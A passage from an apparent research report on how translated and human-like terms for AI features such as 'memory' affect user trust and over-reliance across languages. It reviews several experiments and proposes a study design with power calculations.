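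Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are familiar with human-like machines and quick to notice inauthenticity. A simpler possibility is that the informal style seemed rude. The researchers wrote their instructions to the model in English, and an instruction to be casual may produce replies that sound friendly in one language but rude in another. If so, the Japanese result supports localising tone, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

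Both results could also be due to chance. The researchers compared three human-like versions with the machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers estimated the effects separately for each country, and a significant result in one country but not in another doesn't show that the two countries differ. They call these results exploratory, which is fair, but they write much more confidently in the abstract that designs which foster trust in one country may reduce it in another.

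### Why the trust game doesn't settle the question

The experiment localised the chatbot's name, which was Alex in English and a local equivalent in other languages. Everybody who saw a name saw one that suited their language, so the experiment can't show whether a local name had a different effect from a foreign one. The researchers also didn't vary the words "assistant", "memory" or "thinking".

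A trust game also measures a different kind of trust from the one this report is about. Participants had to guess whether the chatbot would share its points, and the researchers had told them that it would try to maximise its own. A participant could sensibly keep all their points and still believe everything the chatbot says about penicillin, or send half out of generosity and believe none of it.

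Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that, in ordinary conversations, human-like design "did not produce the hypothesized harms of over-trust". But the study couldn't have detected most of those harms, because people chatted about subjects like food and weren't given a set of wrong answers to accept or reject. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to medical or financial advice.

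### Words for "memory" in eight languages

Companies have already made choices about localisation. In 2026 OpenAI published its announcement of ChatGPT's new memory system in many languages, so researchers can compare the translations.

| Language | Name of the feature | What the word usually suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | *memori* (メモリ) | Computer memory; a person's memory is *kioku* |
| Korean | *memori* (메모리) | Computer memory; a person's memory is *gieok* |
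| Bengali | *memori* (মেমোরি) | An English loanword; the older word is *smriti* |
| Traditional Chinese | *jìyì* (記憶) | A person's memory; the hardware is *jìyìtǐ* |
| Swahili | *kumbukumbu* | Remembrance, but also written records |
| Thai | *khwam cham* (ความจำ) | The ability to remember |
| Amharic | *mahdere tiwista* (ማህደረ ትውስታ) | Roughly, a file of recollections |

The Saudi newspaper Okaz used the Arabic word *dhākira* (ذاكرة) in its report on the same announcement. Like the English "memory", the word covers both human and computer memory.

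For the same ChatGPT feature, a user in Tokyo sees a Japanese label that suggests a component, while a user in Taipei sees a Chinese label that suggests a mind. If words for human memory cause over-trust, users who see the Chinese label should be more at risk. However, comparing the two groups would not test this well, because they also differ in many other ways.

Translators don't always stick to one word. In Thai, OpenAI also uses *khwam song cham*, which is closer to "recollections", and uses both terms for saved memories. In Amharic, individual saved memories are called "recollections", without the "file".

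The surrounding text can also bring back a human comparison that the label avoids. OpenAI's Japanese text uses the loanword for the feature but explains that users can have ChatGPT *kioku* something, using the word for human remembering. The Korean version also mixes the loanword with the ordinary verb for "remember". Both versions, along with the Thai, Swahili, Taiwanese and Hong Kong ones, compare the older memory system to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Changing only the label would leave this wording in place.

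By contrast, all six of those versions keep the English word "dreaming", OpenAI's name for the background process that rewrites stored text. The Swahili title, OpenAI's *Msingi imara zaidi wa kumbukumbu ya ChatGPT*, leaves it out and means "a stronger foundation for ChatGPT's memory". The titles of OpenAI's Bengali and Amharic versions mean much the same. To a reader who knows no English, "dreaming" is just a product name with no suggestion of sleep. An untranslated metaphor may therefore be the least human-like version, though it also doesn't explain the process.

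The Swahili text also translates "model" as *muundo*, an ordinary word for a structure or form, so readers see the odd claim that the structure remembers a user's camera equipment.

### "Assistant", "thinking" and the help pages

This comparison covers one company and one word. For the other two words, dictionaries at least show the choices translators face. In Chinese, an assistant can be a *zhùshǒu*, a helper in general, or a *zhùlǐ*, more of an office job title. Japanese has the loanword *ashisutanto* and the older *joshu*, which might describe a scientist's or a detective's assistant. "Thinking" could become *kangaeru*, the everyday Japanese verb, or *suiron*, a technical word for inference. A translator can therefore make the product seem more or less human than it does in English without mistranslating.

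Translations can also add a claim about competence. Okaz calls ChatGPT *al-musāʿid al-dhakī*, "the smart assistant", whereas "assistant" alone doesn't indicate how good it is.

*Towards Global AI Inclusivity* (2024), which presents a multilingual dataset of AI terms, argues that translating such terms makes the field easier for outsiders to understand. It also reports that the share of terms left as English loanwords varies widely between languages. Easier understanding would be a benefit, but a familiar word may also be more human-like. In Japanese, replacing *memori* with *kioku* would make the label both more native and more human-like. Designers may therefore have to choose between better localisation and less human-like wording.

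Santini would let localisers replace the metaphor itself as well as the word. ChatGPT's memory could become a notebook, for instance, or whatever people in a community use to keep track of things. A notebook has one clear advantage for calibration, because people know it contains only what somebody wrote down.

For some users, explanations they can read would probably be more useful than a better label. The makers' documentation can explain what the word "memory" leaves out, but it isn't always in the user's language. OpenAI's Swahili announcement includes sample chats that show memory working and failing, all in English. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — રિલીઝ નોટ્સ* (2026), a help page in Gujarati, opens with a notice that it is a machine translation, and leaves words such as "context" in English. Korean readers who open OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* see a note that no Korean translation is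 available yet, followed by the English text.

### Drafts in a familiar style

Two experiments with Japanese speakers address reliance more directly. Both varied the language or style of AI-generated text rather than the name of a feature.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees use their own language to write difficult emails to a supervisor, such as ones asking for a favour or refusing a task. Each participant wrote one email alone and two with AI drafts. One draft was direct, which is more typical of American business writing, and the other was indirect and apologetic, which is more typical of Japanese.

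Japanese participants relied slightly more on the draft when it was written in the indirect Japanese style, which was more familiar to them. On average, 90% of the words in their finished emails came from the draft when it was indirect, compared with 87% when it was direct. Style had no clear effect on Americans, who kept about 94% of either draft.

More reliance does not by itself mean better calibration. An email has no single correct wording, and Sakai and colleagues did not plant mistakes for people to catch. If they had, people might well have left more of those mistakes in the finished email when the draft sounded right to Japanese readers.

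The drafts also differed in content as well as style. In the English versions of one scenario, the direct draft asked for leave from Wednesday to Friday, and the indirect one from Thursday evening to Sunday. Some participants may have edited details like these rather than the tone. In addition, the analysis included only people who had asked to see both drafts. That was 97% of the eligible Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans, so the Americans who remained were probably unusually willing to use AI.

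### The same people in two languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested each participant in two languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with half the questions in each language. With each question they saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

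Participants were more willing to rely on replies in Japanese than in English, whether the AI sounded certain, fairly certain or doubtful. "I think" has a standard Japanese translation, but people don't seem to take it as the same warning. Japanese speakers use such phrases so often that they may hear them as politeness, so an accurate translation could still lose most of the original's effect on readers.

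GPT-4o already hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers tend to do, but following this local custom didn't protect readers either, because they discounted the doubt. When the researchers had the model express its confidence in words, 59% of its Japanese expressions conveyed doubt, far more than in English.

Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would rely on a wrong answer from GPT-4o that sounded certain. They multiply the share of confident replies that people relied on by the share of the model's confident replies that were wrong:

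| | People relied on it | It was wrong | Estimated over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The estimate for Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the one for English. Most of this difference comes from the model. People relied on confident replies about 1.2 times as often in Japanese, but those replies were wrong about 1.3 times as often. Even if better wording made readers of Japanese exactly as cautious as readers of English, they would still accept more wrong answers because the model gave them more. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the gap between languages may be smaller in current models.)

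The estimate also rests on an assumption, because participants never saw a whole answer and the researchers couldn't observe whether they would have rejected the wrong ones. The error rates came from a separate set of exam questions. The English figure averages all three groups of bilinguals, so the table doesn't strictly compare the same people across languages, although the researchers' main comparison did.

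*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should adjust a system's human-likeness to suit its competence and its audience's culture. This is sensible in principle, but a system's competence varies by task and, as the figures for GPT-4o suggest, by language, so a single setting for Japan would be too high for some answers and too low for others.

### Measuring trust in translation

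No published experiment appears to have compared an AI term with a localised alternative and measured trust or acceptance of wrong answers. Langer and colleagues ran their experiments on AI terminology in English and recommended repeating them in other languages. They pointed out that "robot" and "artificial intelligence" might be closer in meaning in some languages than in English.

Asking people how much they trust a system would be a poor way to run such a test, because the word "trust" also needs translating. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (2024) describes developing German and Japanese questionnaires about how people see voice assistants. The relationship between "trust" and "reliance" depended on culture and was difficult to translate. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) surveyed people from just over half of Africa's countries about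 what trust means to them, but in English. It recommends further studies in people's home languages and describes questionnaires as weak instruments for this purpose. If trust averages 5 in a Swahili survey and 4 in an English one, the difference may arise because the word for "trust" means something different in each language.

Decisions about right and wrong answers are much easier to compare. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, uses four categories that would suit a test of localised words:

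| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

A better word would reduce detrimental adherence and leave correct adherence nearly unchanged.

### An experiment with three wordings

The test would compare the original word, a local alternative and a plain description of what the feature does. For "memory", the labels might be:

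| Language | Original word | Local alternative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | *memori* | *kioku* | "Saved information" |
| Traditional Chinese | "Memory", in English | *jìyì* | "Saved information" |
| Swahili | "Memory", in English | *kumbukumbu* | "Saved information" |

Native speakers would need to check the labels and translate the descriptions. They should also rate beforehand how human each label and description sounds, since the comparison depends on that. "Saved information" is slightly too narrow for ChatGPT, because according to OpenAI its memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. But a longer description would also teach users about the feature. Researchers who want to test the effect of that teaching should use a separate group.

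The experiment could work like this:

1. On the first day, participants tell an assistant about an invented person, including a peanut allergy, a weekly budget and the time of the last bus home.
2. On the second day, they see one of the three labels on the settings page and beside every answer. Everything else is the same for all three groups.
3. The assistant makes eight suggestions for that person. Four fit the details from the first day, and four conflict with one of them, such as a recipe with peanut sauce.
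4. For each suggestion, participants accept it, reject it or spend a little time looking up the details. They earn money for each right decision.

The suggestions should not contain phrases such as "I think" or "definitely", because Rathi and colleagues found that people's responses to them vary by language. After the last decision, participants should say what the label was. If most of them never noticed it, finding no effect would be weak evidence that the label doesn't matter.

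How many people would this take? Suppose that participants accept 55% of the wrong suggestions with one label and 47% with another. These are roughly the rates that Palod and colleagues found for people who saw a reasoning trace and people who saw arguments for and against an answer. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of judgments in each group is approximately:

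(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ (0.55 − 0.47)² ≈ 610

If each person judges four wrong suggestions, the researchers need fewer people, but more than a quarter of 610. If one person's judgments correlate at 0.1, the number of judgments has to rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1, or 1.3, so each group needs about 200 people, or 600 for the three labels.

| What the researchers want to detect | Judgments per group, one per person | People per group, four judgments each |
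|---|---|---|
| A fall from 55% to 47% | 610 | 200 |
| The same fall, corrected for comparing three pairs of labels | 810 | 265 |
| A fall from 55% to 50% | 1,560 | 510 |
| An effect that differs by 8 points between two countries | 1,220 | 400 |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because Palod and colleagues changed whole paragraphs of explanation, and a label of one or two words is likely to matter less.

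The last row shows that comparing countries takes many more participants. Researchers would have to estimate the effect of the wording in each country and subtract one estimate from the other. Both estimates contain random error, so each group has to be twice as large as in a single-country study. With three labels and two countries, that makes 2,400 people, as many as in the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. This would be enough only if the effects differed by at least eight points. If a label reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by eight points in Japan and by four in Kenya, detecting the difference would take four times as many people.

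The researchers would also have to check how often people accept correct suggestions. If people accept about 76% of these whichever label they see, 200 people per group would usually be enough to rule out a drop of more than about seven points. But a drop of about that size could still outweigh the benefit.

Researchers could save money by recruiting bilingual people and testing each in both languages, as Rathi and colleagues did. But bilingual people may not be typical, and someone who sees *memori* on Monday and "memory" on Tuesday may guess the experiment's purpose. A cheaper first step would be to run the test only in Japanese, where the loanword *memori* and the native word *kioku* are both natural and differ mainly in how human they sound. If the two words led to the same decisions, researchers would have little reason to pay for the comparison between countries.
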